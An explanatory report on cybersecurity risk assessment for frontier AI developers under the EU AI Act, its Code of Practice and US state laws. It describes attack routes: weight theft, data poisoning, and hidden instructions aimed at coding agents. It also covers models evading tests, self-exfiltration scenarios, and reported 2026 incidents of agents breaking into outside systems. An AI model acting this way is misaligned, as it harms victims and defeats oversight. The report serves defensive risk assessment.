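# Cybersecurity risk assessment for developers of general-purpose AI

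## What the assessment is and which laws require it

A cybersecurity risk assessment is a structured judgement of what an attacker could do to an organisation, how likely an attack is to succeed, how much harm it would cause, and how much risk remains once protections are in place. Banks, hospitals and power companies have long carried out such assessments. They are newer for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and unusual because the models being protected can themselves help people attack others. European Union law has in effect required an assessment from these developers since August 2025, and California and New York have passed narrower rules on model security.

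In storage, an AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which software uses to turn an input, such as a question or code, into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. Training takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished file takes almost none. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing how it is used, and can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

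The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, describes as having "significant generality" and being able to perform many distinct tasks competently. Under Commission guidelines, the working test is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. The security duties apply only to a much smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, contains one reason for a review in its Safety and Security chapter,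 reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall into the group, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

### The parts of an assessment

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Security assessors break those two quantities down further. Suppose a developer keeps a copy of its newest model on a server that an outside testing firm can reach. The model's weights are the *asset*, the thing of value. The *attacker* is a criminal group that wants to sell the model or run it. The *vulnerability* is that testers log in with only a password, so one email that tricks a tester into revealing it would give the group access to the server. *Likelihood* is the chance that the group tries this route and succeeds.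 *Impact* is the harm that follows if it does.

The developer then adds a second login step and limits how much data can leave the server. The group might still bribe a tester or find a flaw in the server's software, and this remaining risk is called the *residual risk*. Suppose the assessors put the chance of theft at 5 per cent a year before the changes and 1 per cent after them. The changes have reduced the likelihood but not the impact, because a thief who gets the whole file still gets the whole model. A 1 per cent chance may be tolerable for a model no better than those anyone can download, but far too high for one that could help a criminal shut down a power grid.

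Likelihood is usually the hardest of these to estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are too few known model thefts to do the same, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. Assessors therefore tend to begin by asking who would want the model, what money and skill they have, and whether the defences would stop them. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers likewise name the attackers that their protections must withstand. Security specialists call this approach "threat modelling", while the chapter uses "risk modelling" for the broader task of tracing how any systemic risk could come about.

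### Attacks on the model and attacks made with it

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has to assess whether someone could steal, leak or tamper with the model, and whether someone could use it to attack others. Both are often called "cyber risk", but almost every entry in the assessment differs between the two.

| | Attacks on the model | Attacks made with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The developer's weights, algorithms, servers and data sets | Other people's systems |
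| Attacker | Thieves, spies, disloyal staff, or an AI model with access to the developer's systems | A user of the model, or someone running a stolen copy |
| Vulnerability | Weak logins, unpatched software, too many people with access | Flaws in the victim's software, and safeguards on the model that a user can get round |
| Impact | Loss of the model, or hidden changes to how it behaves | Damage to the victims, possibly to many at once |
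| Main protection | Security mitigations, such as encryption and access controls | Safety mitigations, such as refusal training and output filters |

"Infrastructure" is the word most likely to mislead here. In an attack on the model, it means the developer's own data centres. In an attack made with the model, it usually means critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and other services that a society depends on. A sentence about "protecting infrastructure from cyberattack" could refer to either. The protective measures have little in common, because a developer can lock its own data centre but cannot patch a water company's control system.

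The Safety and Security chapter lists a model's vulnerability to theft or leakage and a lack of appropriate infrastructure security among the possible sources of systemic risk, alongside offensive cyber capabilities. These risks are connected because someone who runs a stolen copy of a model avoids the developer's filters and usage monitoring, and the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account. Poor security for the weights can therefore undo the safeguards against misuse, and theft is more serious when the model is more useful to attackers.

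### The duty in EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four duties for providers, the Act's term for companies that develop models and place them on the market. Point (a) requires them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Under point (b), they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. Point (c) requires them to record and report serious incidents, and point (d) requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

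Point (d) implicitly requires a risk assessment, because no one can judge whether protection is "adequate" without deciding which attackers it must stop and considering what would happen if it failed. Point (b) also requires one, since weak security is itself a source of systemic risk. Attacks made with the model fall under points (a) and (b). A developer might therefore satisfy point (d) by protecting its model well, yet still breach the Article if the model helps any subscriber break into hospital networks.

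The Act itself does not put a grade or a figure on "adequate". The fullest explanation stands in *Recital 115*, on the European Commission's website. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the binding articles, but they create no duties of their own. This one names the dangers that protection should take into account:

- accidental leakage of the model, for instance when an employee stores the weights on a server open to the public
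- unauthorised release
- circumvention of safety measures, as when a user words a request so as to get past the model's refusals
- cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

The recital also lists what to secure, namely weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The suggested measures are operational security, specific cybersecurity policies, technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access, all "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Protection should cover the model's entire life "if appropriate", which leaves room for argument about how strictly a developer must guard a model that is half-trained or has been withdrawn from sale. *Recital 114*, from the same European Commission site, applies the aim of adequate protection to models inside larger products as well as to those sold alone.

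Recital 115 does not name sabotage or insiders, though "cyberattacks" and "unauthorised access" are broad enough to cover most such threats. The voluntary Safety and Security chapter gives an assessor considerably more detail on both than the law does. It treats as insider threats both hostile acts by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources and accidental leakage. Developers who follow it also check training data for signs of tampering.

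### What the Code of Practice can prove

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on it. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

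Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code creates no obligations beyond those of the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A third way to show compliance will become available when the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. Complying with that standard will give a company a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. The Code carries less legal weight. According to its objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

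The Code's Safety and Security chapter exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, since a better one is available for free. But Article 55(1)(d) of the Act contains no such exemption. A signatory that relied on it would comply with the Code, but whether it also complied with the Act would be, at least in principle, an open question.

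The Code probably matters more in practice than its formal status suggests. For signatories, the European Commission intends to focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines for breaches of the Act's duties. The Code's details are also likely to influence how officials judge non-signatories. A non-signatory need not encrypt its weights exactly as the chapter prescribes, but it should expect to explain why its own method protects them equally well.

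### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an archive copy of the statute). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This covers sabotage, theft and insiders, but not algorithms or data sets, and the company chooses its own level of protection. The law covers attacks made with a model even more narrowly. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single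 incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a skilled hacker directs a model step by step seems to fall outside this definition, whereas the EU Code's category of cyber offence expressly includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains most of the same requirements as California's law. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The clause on unreleased weights in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is identical to California's, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the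 matter, while California asks how it "approaches" it. That should make a vague paragraph about industry best practice harder to defend. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these two laws as possible prime targets.

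### General security standards

Developers can use standards that predate the AI laws and apply to any organisation to run a security programme from day to day. Neither the European nor the American texts explain how to do this. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard against which outside auditors can certify a company, requires a management system for information security, with a repeatable method for assessing risks and a record of which controls the company has chosen and why. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on the assessment itself. An assessor can start from a list of assets and their weaknesses, or from the events the organisation most fears.

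The AI rules draw on such standards but do not rely on them entirely. California and New York require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers tell the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, how far their protections align with international standards or with specialised guidance such as the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights. The specialised guidance is necessary because general standards do not specify how strong an attacker a developer of AI models should prepare for. ISO/IEC 27001 also lets each organisation choose which parts of its business the management system covers, so a reader should check whether a developer's certificate covers the machines that hold the weights.

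## How the assessment fits into the management of systemic risk

A security certificate can show that a developer manages security in an orderly way, but how strong the protection should be depends on what the model can do. Developers who follow the Safety and Security chapter work this out within a wider process covering every systemic risk, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe this process as a cycle in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again.

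The developer completes the full cycle at least once before it places the model on the market. It repeats the cycle when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a new ability. Between full rounds it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates such points. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and does not recommend it as a policy. This developer tests its model each time the effective computing power spent on training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. New tools and wider access give attackers more ways in, so these are sensible moments to review security too.

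### Where security enters the cycle

Every developer that follows the chapter must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Cyber offence covers models that help attackers find flaws in software, write code to exploit them, or attack many targets at once. The developer also looks for other risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios for how each risk could arise.

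The chapter lists theft of the model as a source of systemic risk, not as one of the four risks themselves. Sources are factors that can give rise to harm alone or together with others, and the ease of removing a model's guardrails is another. Theft therefore belongs in the scenarios for the four risks, and a developer whose misuse scenarios cover only paying customers leaves out one of the main routes to harm. In a biological scenario, a group might buy a stolen copy of the model and ask it for help with a pathogen. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model might copy its own weights to an outside server.

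During the analysis, the developer gathers background information, tests the model, traces how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The background information can include past incidents and signs that someone has tampered with the training data. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenarios would. If an attacker could steal and retrain the model, testing only the safeguarded version that customers use would understate the risk. Evaluation teams therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, but Samwald and colleagues warn that such access can weaken security.

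The results also determine how well the developer guards the weights, so a test that misses a dangerous ability can leave the model with too little protection. This has become more of a problem. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before.

The developer then compares the results with criteria it set beforehand, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it can restrict or withdraw the model and add safety and security mitigations. The safety mitigations have to withstand attempts to get round them. The developer can strengthen the security mitigations in stages as the model becomes more capable, and keeps them in place until it publishes or securely deletes the weights.

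In the August 2025 version of METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The hypothetical developer must reach the third of RAND's five security levels before it develops such a model, but it needs identity checks on users of the advanced hacking abilities only before it releases the model to outsiders. That order makes sense because thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, well before any customer can use the model.

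### Why theft can cancel other safeguards

Filters and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy of the model. Refusal training changes the weights, so the refusals come with the copy, but the thief can undo them with further training, for instance on examples in which the model answers harmful requests. This takes far less computing power than the original training. A developer that accepts a dangerous ability because its filters and refusals work is therefore also assuming that nobody will steal the weights.

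Safety engineers have long worried about single events that defeat several layers of protection at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where one tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Theft of a model's weights could similarly defeat several of the developer's safeguards against misuse at once.

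A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much preventing theft can matter. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of expected harm a year without safeguards and 1 unit with them, and the chance of theft is 5 per cent a year. If every theft put the model in the hands of the people the safeguards should stop, the expected harm would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95 units. Halving the harm that gets past the safeguards would lower the total only to about 5.5 units, while cutting the chance of theft to 1 per cent would lower it to about 2.

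Not every theft would lead to misuse. A rival company might steal a model to learn how it works or to sell access to it, and would have its own reasons to keep the copy away from terrorists. If only one theft in ten led to misuse, the total in the example would fall to about 1.5 units, and better filters would help about as much as better security. An assessor should therefore estimate both how likely a theft is and what the thief would do with the model.

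Commercial theft can still cause harm, because the rival may guard its copy badly and someone else may steal or leak it. The rival could also use the model to speed up its own AI research. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for strong security in its framework, arguing that unrestricted access to a sufficiently capable model could help a threat actor progress to still more powerful ones (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

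Computing power also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. The largest models need several specialised chips to run even one copy, so a thief with only a laptop could not run them, though anyone with money and a plausible identity can rent the chips. Limited access to chips would probably hamper a cyber campaign that needs thousands of copies working at once, but it would do much less to stop someone who needs one copy to answer questions about a pathogen.

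Some safeguards also still work, at least in part, after a model is stolen. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, the stolen copy may lack that knowledge too, and the thief would need data and skill to restore it. Theft also adds little danger when anyone can already download an equally capable model, which is the reason for the exemption in the chapter's security commitment. The argument is strongest for a model that has dangerous abilities no public model shares and that relies on filters and refusals to contain them.

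### Who is responsible

An assessment is less reliable if the people who carry it out gain from a favourable answer. Measure 8.1 of the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A developer can presume that it meets the measure if it fills them as follows, in a way that suits the risks of its models:

- **Oversight:** a board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another independent body supervises the whole process.
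- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, conducts risk assessments and monitors how the owners manage the risks.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the process works.

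The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. If assessors found that a launch should wait two months while engineers moved the model's weights to better-protected servers, the head of product would lose two months of sales. A head of product who also signed off the assessment could avoid the delay by judging theft slightly less likely. Since so few model thefts are on record, colleagues would struggle to show that the judgement was wrong.

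Ownership stays with the heads of research and product because they control the schedules and budgets and can change the work that creates the risk. For small and medium-sized companies, Samwald and colleagues ask only that one executive be assigned support and monitoring, and do not repeat the ban on combining that task with other work. They do not specify a role for the head of information security, so each developer has to decide what it should be. A security team that assesses the protections it built has a conflict of interest much like the head of product's.

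### Three ways to organise the work

An assessor needs a way to check the assessment for large gaps. Ee and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare three approaches from cybersecurity. Applying each one to the server that outside testers use to access a new model shows how the approaches differ.

An assessor who works **by function** lists the activities every organisation needs, such as governance, access control and monitoring, and checks what each one achieves. For the test server, the assessor would ask who approves access and who reads the logs. These activities help even against attacks nobody has foreseen. But the list gives little guidance on what to do first, or on whether the activities together cover the likely threats.

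Working **by lifecycle stage** means assessing development, release and later operation in turn. The assessor would ask whether engineers designed the test server securely before the model was ready, and who shuts it down after the tests. Problems are cheaper to fix early, so software developers talk about "shifting left", or moving work earlier on the timeline. This approach can miss activities that belong to no single stage, such as vetting staff, and it covers little of what outsiders are doing.

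An assessor who works **by attacker technique** starts from methods that attackers have used or that researchers have shown to be possible. On the test server, an attacker might trick a tester with a fake login page and then copy the weights out in small pieces to avoid notice. MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, is a starting point. Ee and colleagues proposed extending such catalogues to attacks that people carry out with models, while limiting public access to keep attackers from using the catalogue as a manual. This approach finds specific weaknesses well but does not cover accidents, such as an employee leaving the weights on an open server.

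Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach, because NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already gave detailed guidance for it, and developing the other two alongside it. They also applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to leading AI companies' July 2023 voluntary commitments. Among other gaps, the commitments lacked a pre-release review tied to the results of the risk assessment, and monitoring and incident response after release. The Safety and Security chapter has since covered both, and it combines all three approaches. It ties tests to the model's lifecycle, organizes governance roles and many controls by function, and has developers name the attackers they plan for.

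### How company frameworks have scored

Companies publish frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks, and outsiders can check these for gaps. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas, one of which is "treatment", meaning security and safety measures.

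| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Governance | Treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 25% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 21% | 23% | 18% |
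| xAI | 22% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 20% | 21% | 18% |

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from lacking commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

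Risk identification had the lowest median. Most companies track between two and four kinds of risk, usually including cyberattacks, and few explain why they leave others out. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. Risk modelling is scored as part of identification. Meta scored 41 per cent on it, xAI 31, and the rest between 4 and 29. Meta publishes scenarios such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and xAI breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company publishes estimates of how likely or how severe its modelled scenarios are.

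A company can describe its security measures in detail but say little about the risks they are meant to address. Amazon scored 74 per cent for security measures, the highest of the 12 companies, because it names specific encryption standards and describes its infrastructure over nearly three pages, but it scored only 11 per cent for identifying risks. xAI and Naver scored zero for security measures. Few companies had the separate roles that the chapter describes. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic gave a detailed account of such an officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that person makes the decisions or checks them.

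The scores apply to documents, so a low score does not prove that a company's security is weak or that it has broken the Code. A high score may also make a company look better than it is. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The criteria resemble parts of the Code but do not match it. Companies earn more credit for having a commitment than for its quality, and graders have to use judgement. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, as the study discloses. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

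## What must be protected at each stage of a model's life

Assessors list everything an attacker might want and update the list as the model moves from training to use to retirement. This helps prevent gaps, such as when a developer promises strong encryption for its model's weights but forgets a test server that holds a second copy. For each asset, assessors decide which of three kinds of damage matters most. Loss of confidentiality means the wrong person reads or copies the asset, loss of integrity means someone alters it, and loss of availability means the people who need it cannot use it.

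### The assets

| Asset | Main concern | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Secrecy | A thief runs the model without the developer's filters |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Secrecy | A thief takes a nearly finished model from a poorly guarded backup |
| Training data | Integrity | An outsider plants examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour |
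| Software code | Integrity | An altered line of code switches off a safety filter |
| Algorithmic methods | Secrecy | A rival learns how to train an equally strong model for less money |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Secrecy | One leaked key opens the storage that holds the weights |
| Evaluation environments | Integrity | A model under test reaches the internet or changes its own score |
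| Hidden reasoning traces | Secrecy | A rival trains its own model on them |
| User data | Secrecy | A customer's confidential documents leak from stored conversations |
| Data centres | Availability | A sabotaged cooling system halts training and cuts off customers |

Most assets need more than one kind of protection. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault. These checkpoints need protection from theft because a late one can be almost as capable as the finished model. It may also answer requests that the finished model would refuse, because developers usually train the model to refuse them near the end. Checkpoints also need protection from tampering, since someone who altered the one from which training resumes could affect everything the model learns afterwards.

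Model weights and the methods used to produce them are both secret, but they need different protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so a limit on outgoing data can slow its theft. The same limit may not protect a better training method, which might fit in a short message or in a researcher's memory.

Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full text, a practice called distillation. But the developer's staff need to read the traces to notice any harmful plans in them. The traces can also repeat whatever a user typed, so they need the same protection as user data.

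Logs also belong in the inventory. Samwald and colleagues point out in the Safety and Security chapter that information about a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer notices it. An intruder who can edit the logs can also hide the intrusion.

### From data collection to retirement

Each stage of a model's life adds something to protect or gives someone new access.

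| Stage | New asset or access | Questions for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data sets, data suppliers, collection tools | Where did each data set come from, and who could have altered it? |
| Pre-training (the long first phase of training) | Checkpoints, large clusters of chips | Who can copy or overwrite a checkpoint? Is the protection strong enough for the model at the end of the run? |
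| Post-training (shaping the model's behaviour) | Example answers, scoring rules, versions with few refusals | Who can change what the model learns to prefer? Where are the versions with few refusals? |
| Evaluation | Test questions, isolated test systems, outside testers | Can the model reach anything beyond the test? When does each tester's access end? |
| Internal use | Staff accounts, models with access to company systems | What can the model read, change or run, and who checks? |
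| Release | Public access, user data, copies in partners' data centres | How many places hold the weights, and who runs them? |
| Later updates | New versions, tools and customer customisation | Does the earlier assessment still fit? Who can send a change to every user? |
| Retirement | Old copies, backups, stored logs | Where is every remaining copy, and who will delete or guard it? |

Much training text comes from public websites that anyone can edit, so an attacker can plant material before the developer collects it. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of each data set when it arrives to detect later changes, but the fingerprint will not reveal material planted before collection. Post-training uses much less data and acts on the model's behaviour more directly, so an attacker may need to alter only a few examples or a single scoring rule.

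A developer has to choose a data centre and its protections before pre-training begins, when it can only forecast how capable the model will be. Under the chapter, the developer's framework includes estimates of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. A tier is a measured level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. The estimates can be ranges or probabilities, but the developer has to explain its assumptions. An assessor can compare these dates with the security plan. If the developer expects to reach the next tier in nine months and a better-protected server hall takes a year to build, it has to speed up construction or slow down training.

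### Internal use before release

Staff may use a new model for weeks or months before the public can. It may be the most capable model anywhere during that time, yet customers and independent researchers cannot examine it for faults. Staff may also use it with fewer filters, more computing power per question and wider access to company systems than any customer will have.

The chapter is less strict before a model's release than after it. A developer's framework must take account of the models it is developing and using, as well as those it sells. But the full risk assessment is due only before market release, so a developer could use a strong model internally for months after only lighter tests, unless the results call for more. California's Senate Bill 53 specifically requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

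The greatest exposure comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. To fix a fault in the training software, a coding agent might need to read the company's code, start jobs on the training cluster and use an engineer's credentials. An outsider who hid instructions in a file that the agent reads could then gain much of the engineer's access. The agent could also misuse that access without any outsider, if it pursued its task in a way that nobody intended. An assessor should find out:

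- which accounts the model uses, and whether the logs distinguish its actions from those of staff
- whether it can copy any weights, including its own
- whether it can change the code, data or tests that will shape the next model
- who can switch off its filters, and who can stop it altogether.

Internal use is in some ways easier to control than public use, because the developer knows every user, runs every copy and can shut the model down immediately. Fully assessing every checkpoint would also take a lot of staff time and delay useful work, and the chapter lets developers reuse earlier results that still apply. A reasonable compromise is to complete the security part of the full assessment before the model gets access to sensitive systems or before most staff can use it. Assessors should examine the model as staff will run it, because extra tools and computing power can make it more capable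 than the version tested.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can provide some of the scrutiny that internal use lacks, but only if the developer gives them access to a model it is trying to keep secret. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's study for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), found that developers restrict access for security reasons, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The study drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including staff of AI developers, and Google supported the project.

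Evaluators can have three broad levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model questions and see only its answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine the weights, design, training data and development documents. Deeper access matters more now that some models can distinguish tests from real use, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a black-box evaluation.

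Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks into seven categories. Someone could steal the model, use what the evaluator learns to reconstruct its capabilities without taking the weights, manipulate the model, or bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could accidentally expose sensitive material. The last two categories are stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, and either could enable the other five.

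They then rate the severity of each combination of these categories with six types of access, which range from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure. The ratings reflect expert judgement, so they are better for deciding which access needs the most care than for calculating a probability of theft. The comparison also shows why giving every evaluator the same access makes little sense. A team that tests whether a model helps with hacking may need to send many queries to a version with no refusals, but it doesn't need the training data. A team that studies the model's internal activity may need to observe it closely without being able to copy the weights.

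The recommended controls follow a few established principles. Evaluators get only the access their task requires, and only for as long as they need it. The developer and the evaluator both plan as if an attacker has already broken in somewhere. Hurel and colleagues assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. This matters because a small evaluation firm may have far weaker defences than the developer, and a contract requiring the firm to delete its files would not stop a spy who is already inside its network.

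Evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, so that the weights never leave. This protects the developer but can make the test less reliable, because the developer may be able to see the evaluator's questions. If those questions end up in the developer's training data, the next model could score well by having learned the answers. The evaluator therefore needs to protect its test material, and the two sides need to agree on who can read that material and the logs.

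The RUSI study covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and it leaves out access by regulators and police. A developer has to assess those cases separately and check that the evaluator can contain the model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that independent evaluators as well as developers lost control of AI agents in 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

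The Commission has sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidance on how outside evaluation should work, Virkkunen explained in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. One of the questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

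### When the duty starts and ends

According to the Commission, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Data collection usually begins earlier, so an assessor who waited for pre-training to start would miss the best chance to see where the data came from.

A company training its first model that will meet the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk could also have valuable checkpoints on its servers before it has a confirmed framework. The Act gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will meet the criteria. Under the chapter, the company then has up to four weeks to confirm its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

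The chapter's security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps it for research therefore has to keep guarding it. Secure deletion is difficult because copies may remain in backups, with cloud partners or on an evaluator's machines. Once the weights are published, there is no point in keeping them secret, but people who download them still need a way to check that nobody has altered their copy. The developer also still holds user data, credentials and servers that may give access to its other models.

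### The exemption for weaker models

Guarding weights against skilled attackers is expensive and slows research. The chapter exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one, so developers can concentrate their protection on models whose theft would add to the danger. As public models improve, the exemption covers more old models, so a developer does not have to guard every retired model forever.

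That argument applies to the secrecy of the weights but much less to the other assets. Suppose a hospital uses an exempt model to summarise patients' records. A saboteur who changed the model so that it left out certain drug allergies would endanger patients, even if better models were available for download. A thief who copied the stored records would harm them too. If the exempt model shares servers or credentials with a stronger one, weak protection for the first also gives attackers a route to the second.

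Comparing capabilities is difficult as well. A model might score lower than a public one on general tests but be better at finding software flaws. New tools or further training could also make it more capable after the comparison. Assessors would do better to apply the exemption to one asset at a time. They could relax measures that only keep the weights secret, retain those that protect users and shared systems, and repeat the comparison after every major update. Data protection law and the AI Act's own cybersecurity duty apply in any case.

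### Whether the AI Act reaches internal tests

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that causes harm during a test, before the developer has placed it on the market. The question became urgent in summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Soares reported in September that experts disagreed, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) set out the opposing positions on 14 October.

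Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exclusion in equally broad terms. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that has gone into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

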